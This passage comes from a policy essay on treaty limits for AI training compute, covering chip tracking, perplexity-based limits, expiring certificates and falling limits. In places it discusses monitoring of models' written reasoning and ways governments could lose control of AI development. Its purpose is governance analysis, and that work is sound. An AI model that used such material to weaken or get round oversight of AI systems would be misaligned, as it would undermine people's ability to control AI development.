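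The government would tighten or loosen the shares according to measurements of what models can do. It could also start with a safety share of only 5%, change the publication rules until they produced safety research without too much progress in capabilities, and then raise the share to 25%. AI Futures Project points out that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas the time would be most valuable later. A good schedule would therefore tighten as models improved.

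In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario that includes Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, countries cap growth at one doubling a year by trading compute permits, then pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. The cap appears to apply to economic growth, not to training runs. If a training limit also doubled each year and algorithms improved threefold, the largest lawful run would become six times as effective each year.

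The scenario depends on finding nearly all the chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both governments would allow sales only to licensed customers and send inspectors to chip companies and factories, and the scenario's planners expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of today's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would be 300,000, which could perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 180 days. That is about 470 times the budget in the running example, so counting chips alone would not justify a higher limit at that danger level. The scenario also relies on each side being able to destroy the other's compute as a deterrent.

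### Perplexity as a shared measure

A limit in FLOP has to keep falling because it doesn't account for better algorithms. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that does. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends comparing models by their perplexity on unseen text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is equivalent to the loss in scaling laws, so lower is better.

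On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which. He says it was not clear in advance that the earlier abilities would appear at the scores they did, which is a reason to doubt that testers will always have ample warning.

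He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. This resembles the rule discussed here, but his milestone depends on how well people can monitor models rather than on whether they can catch violators, so companies could meet it while nobody could find a hidden cluster. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

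A developer can check the score during a run and stop when it reaches the limit, no matter how efficient its algorithm is. Pachocki himself lists four problems. Companies use different test data, a score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect improvements made after the initial training, such as step-by-step reasoning. And since nobody knows the lowest possible score, a small gain near it may mean a large jump in ability.

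Zvi Mowshowitz shows how serious the third problem is in his newsletter thezvi. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them, because OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Companies have made some progress on comparing their scores. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with the same method of dividing text into pieces, and got 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies divide text differently, so Microsoft suggested that they might have to convert their scores to a common unit.

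The figures also come from OpenAI's own code, which Pachocki concedes is a poor test of early models such as GPT-2. Under a limit, a developer would benefit from a bad score, and a model trained on little code might get one while being very capable at other things. Inspectors would need access to the model and a secret set of varied texts, and they could not test a model they had not found. Perplexity therefore belongs with the separate ceiling based on evidence about the models. The parties could also use it to keep the compute limit up to date, by tracking how much compute lawful developers need to reach a fixed score as algorithms improve.

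### Why lowering the limit is harder

If testers find that the larger models are dangerous, the parties can stop new runs within days, but the existing models will remain. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips and saves intermediate versions. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government.

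Policing the model afterwards is also much harder than policing its training. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Inspectors certified to find clusters of 100 chips would then need to find clusters of perhaps eight.

For the same reason, the condition on hidden training should use the highest limit ever in force, not the current one. Suppose the parties raise the limit to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then discover that the danger level is 2 × 10²⁵, which makes the budget 2 × 10²⁴. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would prevent new models above the budget and slow hidden projects' learning, but a violator could still start from a model trained under the higher limit.

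Barnett sorts the ways in which governments could lose control by how easily they could recover.

| Development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| States refuse international inspection | Reversible |
| Existing chips spread beyond what governments can track | Difficult to reverse |
| Society comes to depend on AI systems | Difficult to reverse |
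| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible to reverse |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible to reverse |

Governments can often repair monitoring, but they cannot take back what larger training runs produce. A drafter could therefore require strong evidence to raise the limit and much weaker evidence to lower it. Barnett also argues that nobody can tell in advance where a point of no return lies, and recommends acting early. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, similarly thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake when it matters most, as he explains in a 2026 lecture series.

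### Better algorithms and unused advances

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If better monitoring had justified a tenfold higher limit, progress would cancel the increase in about 25 months at the lower rate and about 7 months at the higher rate. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. A treaty that restricted research might slow the rate, and Barnett thinks a government would need some restrictions of that kind to hold capabilities down for more than a few months.

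A long wait between increases also adds to the build-up of unused improvements that Lifland warns about. He calls it a "software overhang" and points out that the improvements can leak or be stolen in the meantime. If methods improved threefold a year during a two-year ban on training, a run at the old limit would then be as effective as one nine times larger before the ban. If the parties also raised the limit tenfold on the day the ban ended, the largest allowed run would be as effective as one 90 times the old limit. With the same increase and sixtyfold progress a year, the factor would be 36,000.

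The parties can avoid much of this by letting developers keep training at the old limit while they wait for the next step. Testers would then see most improvements as they appeared in ordinary models. Methods that work only in larger runs would still accumulate. Lifland would slow research itself by limiting the compute companies spend on it.

### Lapsing certificates, falling limits and reserves

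The simplest safeguard is an expiry date on each increase. In the invented cycle, the monitoring supports 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for about eight months after the certificate, and after 20 months it supports no lawful runs. Without an expiry date, a government with a veto could keep the limit at 3 × 10²⁴ indefinitely by blocking any change. If the increase expired unless renewed, the veto could instead block the renewal, as it could under snapback. The expiry has to come before the monitoring stops supporting the limit. If algorithms improved sixtyfold a year, that would happen after about two months, so a six-month permission would be far too long.

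Alternatively, the limit could fall a little every month unless the parties renewed it. A fall of about 9% a month matches threefold progress a year. Starting from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would then stay within what the certified monitoring supports for about 16 months, even if the parties never met again. After that, hidden compute would take up too much of the shrinking limit. At sixtyfold progress a year, the schedule would fail in less than three months, so the technical staff would have to keep measuring the rate of progress, and the treaty would have to let them correct the schedule. Developers might also rush to train before each reduction, which would leave them less time for safety work.

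A reserve margin means setting the limit below what monitoring supports. The invented cycle already has one, since the parties allow 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a day when the conditions would permit 6.4 × 10²⁴. That margin lasts about eight months at threefold annual progress and two months at sixtyfold, so a reserve covers delays in decision-making but cannot replace an expiry date.

Caps on cluster size help most when an agreement fails. AI Futures Project compares chips left unused for AI development to "dry tinder", because a sudden end to an international deal could lead to extremely fast progress. A cap on how many chips can work together would slow the first large run after a collapse, at least until operators reconnected the chips. The cap is also easier to tighten again than most restrictions. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could power down or disconnect their chips and let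 inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would also shut off the useful AI services that run on the same chips.

### Whether a falling limit would drive states out

A government might accept a low limit that was due to rise, but leave once the limit started to fall. The Iran deal shows that a state can also abandon its limits gradually while officially remaining a party. However, a lower limit in FLOP does not have to mean weaker models. In the invented cycle, six months of progress make a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP as effective as one of 5.2 × 10²⁴ at the start. If the parties then cut the limit to 1.8 × 10²⁴, the largest lawful run would still be slightly more effective than when the cycle began, and after six more months it would be at least as effective as just before the cut.

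Iran gave up part of its programme in return for sanctions relief that another government could withdraw. A training limit would bind both great powers, so a state that left would free its rival from the limit and lose the right to inspect the rival's sites. Leaving would mainly attract a state that expected to win the race that followed or believed its rival was already cheating. Any limit is vulnerable to the first motive. The second becomes more likely when monitoring deteriorates, which is also when the rule lowers the limit. When a certificate expires, the parties should therefore investigate the doubts as well as stop the larger runs.

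The parties could also promise never to lower the limit below a fixed floor, so that states would know when they signed the strictest limit they could face. If a hidden cluster can perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before inspectors find it, a lawful limit of 10²³ adds only about 6% to what a violator could use, and cutting the limit further would hurt honest developers more than it improved safety. If the danger level fell near that floor, the hidden cluster would already be a much bigger problem than the lawful runs.

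A country that limits training on its own might have to raise the limit because of what a rival is doing, even if nothing about the models or the monitoring justifies it. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. It would relax the American risk threshold if China accelerated.
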